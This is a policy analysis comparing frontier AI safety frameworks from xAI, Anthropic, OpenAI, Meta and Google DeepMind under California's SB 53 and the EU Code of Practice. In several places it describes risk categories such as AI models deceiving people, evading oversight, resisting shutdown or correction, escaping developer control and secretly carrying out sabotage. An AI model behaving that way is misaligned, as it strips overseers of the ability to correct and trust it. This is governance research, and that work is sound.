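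It is also doubtful that MASK measures the right thing. xAI uses it to assess loss-of-control risk, reasoning that a tendency to deceive makes loss of control more likely. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That goes a little too far, because a model that lies would be harder to supervise. But a model could do well on MASK and still resist being shut down or corrected. The example limits on power and on accepting changes, which xAI dropped after February, addressed that danger more directly.

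### What xAI changed for SB 53

xAI (2025) opens the next version with the claim that it complies with SB 53. The company titled it a Frontier AI Framework, the Act's term for such a document, but kept nearly all of the August text. A stray footnote and page number from the August file appear in the middle of a sentence about one of the biology tests.

Apart from a footnote quoting the Act and a notice about training data, which a different California law requires, xAI added about 200 words. They cover the following points:

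- xAI refers to two published standards, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and to best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It considers them in annual reviews.
- It protects model weights with encryption, access controls tied to a person's role, and monitoring for unauthorised transfers.
- Before a release, it reviews test results and how well its safeguards work.
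- Before using a model extensively inside the company, it reviews catastrophic risks "like oversight evasion".
- It updates the framework before launching major new capabilities and after incidents.
- The employees it designates as risk owners carry out periodic audits and watch for incidents, using internal tests, automatic alerts and public comments on X.

These additions match seven of the ten subjects that SB 53 requires. xAI already had some text on the other three (thresholds, safeguards and third parties) and left it almost unchanged.

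The audits are weaker than independent audits because the risk owners check their own work in reducing the risks. xAI also does not identify the risk owners by name or position.

The threshold for large-scale harm fell from 100 deaths to 50, and serious injuries now count alongside deaths. The definition also now includes a model that escapes its developer's control or commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. However, it is narrower for cyberattacks. In August, xAI's focus included any cyberattack on critical infrastructure that might cause over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control, so an attack in which a person directed Grok step by step might fall outside the Act's definition. xAI partly avoided this gap by stating that its framework covers more than the Act's catastrophic risks and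 by keeping major attacks on infrastructure among the requests that trigger stronger safeguards.

Both numerical limits stayed the same. In August, xAI wrote next to each limit that it planned to add more thresholds. In December, it repeated both statements but added no thresholds. It also repeated that its "current models" were less capable at cyberattacks than a human professional, although four months had passed and its current models may have been different by then.

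The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence collected up to June 3, criticizes xAI for having no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. The December framework does make some connection, because it presents the two limits as conditions for deployment. But xAI does not state who decides or what happens when a model fails, and it allows that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular test reveals. xAI could therefore release a model that missed a limit without departing from its framework.

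### The June 2026 version and the EU Code

xAI (2026) rewrote much of the framework for the version effective June 30, 2026, this time following the EU's Code of Practice. According to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for staff at AI companies, xAI has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers. xAI adopted all four and credited the Code in a footnote. It then described how it addresses the first three, but gave no such description for manipulation.

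In several places xAI used the Code's sentences almost word for word. The differences are mostly in the parts that would bind it.

| Matter | EU Code | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to go ahead | Signatories "will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | xAI "will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable |
| Steps to make the risks acceptable | Signatories "will" withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again | xAI "may" limit features to trusted users, add controls or assess the model again |
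| Risk tiers | Tiers must be "measurable", and the framework must describe them | "we review the risk tiers", with no description of any |
| Full risk assessment | Before a model goes on the market, and again in certain circumstances | "at least once a year" |

The June framework's promise to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable is firmer than anything in the December version. xAI also made evaluation a precondition for public release and removed the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh the risks. However, the June framework does not define "acceptable". A new model that answered 8% of restricted biology and chemistry questions would fail a stated criterion in the December framework. Under the June framework, the outcome would depend on xAI's overall judgement, with no figure for readers to check it against.

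The June version omits both the limit of 1 in 20 and the MASK limit. xAI also removed the names of all the tests, the list of critical steps in making a weapon, and the names of the outside experts who helped identify those steps. NIST still appears, but only as a publisher of standards.

xAI replaced the named tests with a list of types of evaluation that it "may" use, such as question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. The list repeats the Code's own examples of what a signatory could do, so readers cannot tell from it which of these evaluations xAI carries out.

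In the two-sentence governance section, xAI writes that it has internal structures designed to meet the law, including risk management and regular legal and compliance reviews. The text no longer includes the audits by risk owners or the passage allowing employees to report departures from the framework anonymously. Under the Code, signatories should define responsibilities at every level of the company. Samwald and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. xAI's public text does not show whether it has made any such division.

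Some parts did improve. In December, xAI had claimed its security could stop a motivated thief who was not working for a state. In June, it promised to maintain a written security goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers, and it named a detailed NIST security standard. It dropped its description of its models as weaker than human professionals at cyberattacks and acknowledged that leading models can already give attackers meaningful help. It also added filters and monitoring to its refusal training, and committed to reporting incidents to the authorities within legal deadlines.

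xAI may have written more than it has published. Signatories of the Code must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework even if they publish only a summary, so a fuller version could contain measurable tiers, clear responsibilities and numerical limits. However, xAI does not label the June text as a summary, and a summary would not be enough under SB 53.

### Both versions against SB 53's ten subjects

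The ten subjects come from section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. In the table below, a subject is "addressed" if xAI wrote at least two sentences on it, however general.

| Required subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Addressed | Addressed, without the Frontier Model Forum |
| Capability thresholds | Addressed, with two numerical limits | Addressed, but no threshold stated |
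| Safeguards | Addressed | Addressed |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | One sentence on each | Addressed for release; internal use not mentioned separately |
| Third-party assessment | One sentence, on cyber tests | Absent |
| Updates and modified models | Updates addressed; no rule for modified models | Periodic review, and a list of events that may prompt a new evaluation |
| Security of model weights | Addressed | Addressed in more detail |
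| Critical safety incidents | Addressed | Addressed in more detail |
| Internal governance | Addressed | Addressed in general terms |
| Risks from internal use | One sentence | Absent as a separate subject |

The thresholds row makes the December version look better than it is. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". xAI's two limits measure refusals and honesty, not dangerous capabilities, so a model could become much better at designing pathogens and still meet both.

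In December, xAI described working with outside experts to design its biology safeguards and test questions. This is useful, but it is not the same as letting outsiders assess the risk or check the safeguards. Only the sentence on independent tests of cyber ability clearly describes a third-party assessment.

The June text no longer has that sentence. The nearest equivalent is a reference to SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor examines a company's information security controls over a period of time. Such an audit would not show whether Grok can help make a weapon. On the legislative committee's reading of SB 53, xAI might satisfy the law by stating that it uses no third parties, but the June text has no statement either way.

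It is less clear whether the June version covers internal use. It has no passage on the subject and no longer includes the December sentence about oversight evasion. However, xAI's promise to go ahead only if risks are acceptable covers "use" of a model, which in the Code's glossary includes use by the developer itself. xAI also lists a change in how a model fits into "xAI's systems" as a possible reason for a new evaluation. A lawyer for xAI could argue that these phrases cover internal use, but they don't cover how xAI handles a model that gets around oversight, which SB 53 specifically mentions.

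These gaps do not prove that xAI broke the law. The Act does not set a minimum length for any subject, and the June version may not be xAI's only framework.

### Whether the June version replaced the December one

The June text does not mention California, SB 53 or the December version, so it is unclear which document counts as xAI's framework under the Act.

The June version seems more likely to have replaced the December version than to have supplemented it. Both have the same title and apply to xAI's models in general, with Grok as the example. xAI did not restrict the June version to Europe, and it reused many passages from December. A week before the June version took effect, xAI's *Trust & Safety* page referred to a single "Frontier AI Framework" and did not list separate versions for different places. However, a company dropping its California framework would normally have said so,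 and the June version's heavy use of EU terms would suit a supplement written for the AI Office.

If the December version is still in force, the state could seek a penalty when xAI releases a model that fails either of the two limits and no valid exception applies. If the June version replaced it, the limits no longer bind xAI.

Replacing the framework would also have triggered SB 53's duty to justify a material change within 30 days, in this case by July 30, 2026. Removing every numerical limit would very likely count as material. The June text contains no justification, although xAI could have published one separately.

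The Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, also call for developers to give their reasons publicly. The Code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. The June document has a date but no version number, changelog or reasons.

### How much of the change the law explains

xAI's history can show what changed and when, but not what the company would have published without SB 53, because summit pledges, EU duties and public criticism were pushing it in the same direction at the same time. It is also a poor guide to how other late adopters responded. Still, the wording and dates of xAI's documents make some explanations more likely than others.

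SB 53 almost certainly caused the December additions. xAI cited the Act, dated the document two days before the Act took effect, and added text on subjects the Act lists. The phrasing is also similar. The Act covers models that a developer uses "extensively internally" and models that circumvent oversight, and xAI promised to review "oversight evasion" before "extensive rollout". xAI would not have written that sentence in response to a summit pledge or a critical article. The effect was small, however, since xAI needed only about 200 more words to reach what it regarded as compliance.

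xAI's framework and its two limits date from August 2025, almost six weeks before SB 53 became law, so the law does not explain their origin. xAI may have expected the bill to pass, but it had more immediate reasons to publish. Its Seoul promise was six months overdue, its own deadline had passed in May, the criticism of Grok 4 was a month old, and the EU's duties had begun on August 2. These pressures came so close together that it is unclear from the August document which mattered most.

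The EU is the best explanation for the new material in June. SB 53 requires a review only once a year, so xAI could have waited until December, but EU enforcement was about a month away. From August 2, 2026, the European Commission could request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

It is much harder to explain why the limits disappeared. The Code did not require xAI to remove them, and it called for measurable tiers, which was a reason to keep them. xAI may have wanted to reduce its exposure to SB 53's fines for breaking a framework, since a limit of 1 in 20 is easier to enforce than a promise to keep risks acceptable. It may also have moved the figures into a version for the AI Office, or decided that the tests were out of date. xAI had also become part of SpaceX, which was preparing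 to sell shares to the public, and its lawyers may have re-examined every public promise as a result. WIRED reported on a letter in which several AI safety groups argued that xAI's poor safety record could affect how investors viewed the combined company.

xAI had also weakened its commitments before it could be fined for breaking them. Between February and August 2025 it dropped most of its example limits and changed several firm promises into things it "may" do. The threat of a penalty could have encouraged the same habit in 2026, but the earlier changes show that xAI did not need that threat to make its framework vaguer.

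## How the early adopters' frameworks differ from those written to comply

xAI has used a single framework both to keep its Seoul promise and to meet its legal duties. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two documents: a voluntary safety framework and a separate text written for regulators. Comparing Anthropic's voluntary policy with xAI's legal text would mix differences between the companies with differences between the purposes of the documents. It is fairer to compare the compliance texts with each other first, and then to set the voluntary texts against them.

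The frameworks can be compared on six points: how a company defines severe harm, how it states its thresholds, what happens when a model crosses one, who decides, what outsiders review, and whether the framework covers models used internally.

### Two documents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic presented its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. It was the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers the risks of cyberattacks, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic uses it for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be.

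OpenAI (2026) published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, and said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new document is the frontier AI framework that SB 53 requires in California, so it has to be complete, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a longer framework.

Anthropic's use of two documents affects what California can enforce. The state can fine a large frontier developer for not following its frontier AI framework, and Anthropic has designated the compliance document as that framework. If Anthropic missed a deadline that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, California would have a much weaker case. SB 53 still covers the voluntary policy to some extent, because it also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic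 risk.

Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. The Act does this only for practices that it requires or that a company includes in its compliance document.

The division is less clear at OpenAI, which writes that its two frameworks together describe its practices and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment. A court might have to decide whether that reference makes the appendix enforceable.

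### Two meanings of catastrophic risk

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it has not adopted any legal definition of the term and that it deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents.

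Suppose a Claude model gave a small group expert-level help in making a chemical weapon that killed 60 people. SB 53 would count this as a catastrophe because more than 50 people died. The harm would be far smaller than in the examples in Anthropic's footnote. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, which killed millions.

The two documents also cover different dangers. The voluntary policy has four thresholds:

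- help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to replace scarce experts in developing new ones
- AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings
- the automation of research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

None of these is about cyberattacks or radiological and nuclear weapons, which the compliance document covers. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it considers most important.

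Anthropic's voluntary policy covers automated research, but its summary of the compliance document does not mention it, and SB 53 does not treat faster AI research as a catastrophic risk in itself. The voluntary policy also commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, neither of which SB 53 requires.

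OpenAI's two documents also define harm differently. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition in the compliance text includes any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It doesn't mention the serious injuries that SB 53 counts alongside deaths, although the word "including" means the definition is not exhaustive.

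OpenAI now defines severe harm to include much smaller disasters, but it did not lower its thresholds for dangerous capabilities to match. The upper two of its three tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so a model would have to be just as capable as before to reach them.

### Meta's 2026 framework

Meta is the best late adopter to compare with OpenAI, because it has published a long new framework since SB 53 took effect. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework on April 8, along with a safety report on the Muse Spark model.

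Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* does not name SB 53, but several additions match the Act. Meta now applies the framework to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, promises to give reasons for redactions, describes how it handles incidents, and plans to send authorities summaries of the risks from internal use. The framework goes further than the Act in one respect, by also covering models below the compute threshold if they are likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than existing models.

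The change log lists only two versions, from February 2025 and April 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) also lists a version 1.1, dated July 14, 2025.

Meta made its thresholds easier to reach. In 2025 the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model now reaches the high threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it. A model that is one of several useful tools for an attacker could therefore reach the new threshold even if it would not have reached the old one.

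At the same time, Meta made its prescribed responses milder. At the critical threshold, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high threshold, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than the change in labels. In the passage METR quotes from the older framework, Meta would stop development only if it could not mitigate the risk. Under the new one, it may continue developing a critical model only after it has tested safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

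At the critical threshold, Meta promises to protect model weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Oddly, its promise for the less dangerous high threshold has no such limit.

### Compliance text against compliance text

OpenAI is the early adopter in this comparison, and Meta and xAI are the late adopters.

| Point | OpenAI, May 2026 | Meta, April 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
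|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm, without figures | No figure |
| Thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; none for manipulation | Three risk levels, with some numerical test results | Mentions risk tiers but describes none |
| Response | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | No deployment until the risk is "moderate or lower" | Goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
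| Who decides | Refers to the Preparedness Framework | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated |
| Outside review | OpenAI "may" seek it | "Where appropriate" | No passage on outside assessment of risks |
| Internal use | Only in some cases | Regular assessments, with summaries for authorities "as appropriate" | No separate passage |

Meta gives the most detail that readers can check. To judge whether a model could contribute to a major cyberattack, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges in which the model must find a hidden piece of text. It scores the model by pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta treats the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the model as high-risk and does not release it until harder tests are complete.

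A limit of 75% may sound lenient, but ten attempts make it quite sensitive. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, a model would reach the limit when:

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75

This gives p ≈ 0.13, so a model that solves the challenges on only 13% of attempts would move on to the harder tests. This is only a rough guide because real challenges vary in difficulty. In the harder tests, a single success can be enough for a high rating, for example if the model breaks into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off any alarms.

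Meta's wording is sometimes less exact than its numbers. One sentence in its list of steps appears to require the harder tests for models *below* 75%, which contradicts the rest of the list. This could matter if a regulator tried to enforce the text.

The limits on safeguards are easier to meet. Meta requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse questions that could help someone develop biological weapons. The requirement drops to 40% under a typical set of attempts to defeat the safeguards. xAI's former limit allowed fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions to get through, while Meta would accept 1 in 5 even without an attack. The companies used different questions, so these rates are not directly comparable. Meta also calls its figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier releases.

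Meta also uses MASK, the honesty test on which xAI once allowed a dishonesty rate of just under 50%. Meta requires a score of at least 40% once a model can complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or can secretly carry out a harmful task alongside the one a user requested. If that score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie, a model could lie in up to 60% of cases and still pass.

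OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do, such as giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, though its compliance text has no numerical limits. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's text has gaps too. It lists harmful manipulation as one of its four risks but sets no tiers for it, because OpenAI considers its approach to this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Most of the text's loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory.

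xAI's June framework, which took effect a month after OpenAI's document came out, resembles it closely in places. Both contain the words "we review the risk tiers", but only OpenAI goes on to describe any. Both also describe internal governance as structures designed to meet the law, with continuing legal and compliance reviews. xAI may have worked from OpenAI's text, although both companies also followed the EU Code.

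Meta is also clearer than OpenAI about who decides. Its Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessments and reports to the Chief AI Officer, who must approve deployments. The board oversees compliance. OpenAI's compliance text names the legal entities responsible in the United States and Europe, but defers to the Preparedness Framework on who approves a release.

Meta also promises more than OpenAI on internal use. OpenAI covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. Meta counts internal deployment as a form of deployment and plans to assess it regularly, although it notes that not every requirement applies to every form of deployment.

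### Voluntary text against compliance text

The early adopters' voluntary frameworks differ from one another as well.

| Point | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), April | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Existential threats or destabilised global systems, for example | Harm "at severe scale" in the weapons threshold | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
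| Thresholds | Four, mostly in words | Critical Capability Levels, with added tracked levels | High and Critical |
| Response | Planned safeguards; a promised delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Approval of a safety case before broad deployment | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in some cases | An internal governance body | Safety Advisory Group approves threat models and advises on releases |
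| Outside review | Required in some cases, plus a yearly check of procedures | "Where required or appropriate" | Optional |
| Internal use | Published analyses of some internal models | Large-scale internal use, for advanced AI research abilities | Safeguards during development at Critical |

All three companies word their weapons thresholds so that competitors' progress does not make the thresholds harder to reach. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic with the best AI models of 2023. The passage METR quotes from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework uses a baseline without generative AI. If a company compared each model with the best one already available, every model might seem to add little, and none would cross the threshold. Meta also uses a baseline without advanced AI. xAI's June framework has no comparable passage.

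The voluntary frameworks are stronger than most compliance texts on the automation of AI research, but even there the thresholds are hard to apply. Anthropic treats its threshold as crossed if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a year in which training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined factor of:

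3 × 3 = 9

Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled in speed if an 81-fold improvement takes one year.

Anthropic has changed this threshold twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In July it clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. It acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define in practice. In February it had already said that ruling out that the previous version had been met required more subjective judgement than it would like.

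Meta's new framework includes a similar test: whether a model can do the work of a senior research engineer at the company. Early adopters are therefore no longer the only developers with such a test.

#### When a company would stop

Anthropic, the earliest adopter, promised in the first version of its voluntary policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. On this point, the policy is weaker than the compliance texts.

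Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

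Neither promise applies if even one competitor has a similar model and weak safeguards. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic could still pause and says it would strongly consider doing so, but the policy does not require it to.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies.

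OpenAI's and Meta's compliance texts have no condition that depends on what competitors do. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high. This commitment is firmer on paper, although OpenAI decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more specific than its compliance text because it ties each level to a response. The compliance text describes three tiers without assigning a particular safeguard or decision to any of them.

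#### Outsiders and internal models

Anthropic's voluntary policy gives people outside management more power than any of the compliance texts do. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve the Risk Report. The trust can also request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

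Anthropic must otherwise commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The duty is therefore narrow, but its terms are demanding. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see a version of the report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

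The policy also provides for a third party to check, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Like the audit Illinois will require from 2028, the check does not cover whether the procedures are strict enough.

The other early adopters promise less. Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", which is no firmer than Meta's wording. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, considers the update an improvement overall, but calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

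For internal models, the frameworks differ mainly in what the public learns. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Meta promises only to send summaries to authorities, and California keeps such summaries confidential. Google DeepMind has extended its approach to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities, in a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering.

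### Which differences hold in both comparisons

xAI differs from the early adopters in both comparisons. Its June framework describes no thresholds and has no separate passage on internal use. OpenAI's compliance text has both, as do the early adopters' voluntary frameworks. Late adoption doesn't explain the gap, because Meta was also late and has both.

Meta's framework is at least as specific as OpenAI's compliance text on thresholds, decision-makers and internal use. Anthropic's voluntary policy goes further than Meta's framework on outside review and on publishing information about internal models, but Meta has a firmer rule on when it would withhold a model.

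Meta's clearest omission is nuclear and radiological weapons, which SB 53 lists among the sources of catastrophic risk. Meta treats them as a subject for further research because access to materials, more than knowledge, limits who can build a nuclear weapon. OpenAI lists them in its compliance text but gives a similar reason for focusing on biological and chemical threats. Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary frameworks have no threshold for them either, but the weapons threshold that METR quotes from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covers nuclear and radiological threats as well as chemical and biological ones.

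Other late adopters also had substantial frameworks before SB 53's duty began, so the law could not have caused the differences among them. Under the version of Microsoft's framework that METR quoted in December 2025, a model is high-risk if it gives someone with a science or engineering education meaningful help with a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That is close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. Amazon had thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but promised only "appropriate safeguards" when a model crossed one. Nvidia had no capability thresholds, but included conditions for halting development.

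The early adopters' more lasting advantage is that they promise things the law does not require, such as Anthropic's regular Risk Reports and OpenAI's specific responses at each threshold. But those promises are harder for California to enforce because they are in voluntary documents. If Meta relies on its 2026 framework to comply with SB 53, California might be able to enforce that framework's 75% testing rule but not Anthropic's promise of an outside review.

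## How expert raters score early and late adopters

Two groups of raters have scored safety frameworks: researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and a panel that the Future of Life Institute convenes for its AI Safety Index. On average, both rate the early adopters higher. But SaferAI's researchers scored only documents from before SB 53 took effect, and the panel's evidence did not include xAI's and OpenAI's compliance texts. The ratings are therefore better evidence of the late adopters' starting point than of the law's effect.

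### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

In their December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies on METR's list against 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each criterion is a short checklist. For example, a company meets one criterion by clearly stating the most risk it will accept in each risk area it covers, and it can do this by describing a scenario.

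Scores run from 0% (no mention) through 25% (partly addressed), 50% (moderately addressed) and 75% (well addressed) to 100%. Raters give a company a lower score for saying it "may" do something than for saying it will. On the criterion about accepted risk, Meta received 75% because it described, for every area, the outcomes it wanted to prevent. xAI received 50% because it gave a figure for deaths and damage from misuse but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind received 10% for referring to "severe harm" without defining it.

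One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The group published its reasons for each score, with quotations, so readers can dispute individual judgements.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
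| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| **Early adopters, average** | **27%** | **23%** | **35%** | **32%** | **29%** |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
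| **Late adopters, average** | **14%** | **16%** | **18%** | **21%** | **17%** |
| Magic (neither group) | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver (neither group) | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |

The early adopters average 29% and the late adopters 17%. Both figures are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice managing serious risks. SB 53 sets no such standard, so a framework that scores 17% could still comply.

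Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the early adopters' lead. Google DeepMind scored only three points above the late adopters' average, and below both G42 and Meta. With three companies in one group and seven in the other, a single company can change its group's average substantially.

The groups differ most on safeguards, where the early adopters average 35% and the late adopters 18%. They are closest on risk analysis, where no company scored above 28%.

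Some of the overall gap between early and late adopters reflects parts missing from companies' frameworks. The six companies whose frameworks contain all nine parts on METR's checklist average 25% in the SaferAI study, and the other six average 13%. Among the six with complete frameworks, the three early adopters average 29% and the three late adopters (Meta, Microsoft and G42) average 21%. The early adopters' lead is therefore 8 points among companies with complete frameworks, compared with 12 points overall.

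### Combining every company's best practice

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

Several of those best practices come from late adopters. G42 scored 90% for its risk committee, and Amazon scored 74% for describing how it protects model weights. Nvidia scored 75% for building risk awareness into daily work, which includes regular safety drills. Meta had the highest score for modelling how harm could occur. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer was not one of the five companies that the study treats as leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI).

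The 54% figure shows that companies could promise much more without inventing new practices, at least on governance, where the combined score is 75% and the median is 20%. On risk analysis, however, even the combined score is only 39%. A company that wanted to set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, and then prove that its safeguards kept the risk below that level, would find no good example among its competitors.

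It is less certain that one company could keep all these promises at once. A practice may suit one developer but not another, and a company with less capable models may find it easier to promise strict measures because it is less likely to need them.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the Summer 2026 edition of its index in July. Seven academics and governance experts graded nine companies, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The index's 37 indicators cover six domains, including safety frameworks.

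The institute gave reviewers sheets that summarise each company's documents, along with any answers to its survey. Each reviewer then gave a letter grade for every domain they covered, applying an absolute standard and deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute converted the letters to points (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on) and averaged them, but it keeps the individual grades confidential.

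The table compares the framework grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, which used evidence up to November 8, 2025.

| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Documents on the 2026 sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Voluntary policy, April 2026; compliance framework, March 2026 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 |
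| Meta | D+ | C- | Frameworks of July 2025 and April 2026 |
| xAI | D+ | D | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | D- | None of its own |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | None of its own |
| DeepSeek | F | F | None of its own |
| Mistral | Not included | F | None of its own |

Only two of the seven late adopters, Meta and xAI, appear in the index. Meta's grade rose by one step and xAI's fell by one. On average, the two stayed about one full letter grade below the three early adopters. When converted back to points, the early adopters' grades average 2.3 in both editions, while those of Meta and xAI average 1.3 in the first and 1.35 in the second.

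The four companies without a framework could still get some credit for signing general safety commitments, and reviewers credited Z.ai and Alibaba for their safety teams. Z.ai's D- is only one step below xAI's D, although xAI had published a framework and Z.ai had not. The lowest grades are therefore a poor guide to which companies have written a framework.

#### Why xAI's fall says nothing about SB 53

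xAI's first framework for SB 53 had been public for five months by June 2026, but the institute's sheets list only the August 2025 document. The institute's summary, however, includes xAI among the companies that had recently published and updated fuller frameworks. The version that took effect on June 30 came too late for the index.

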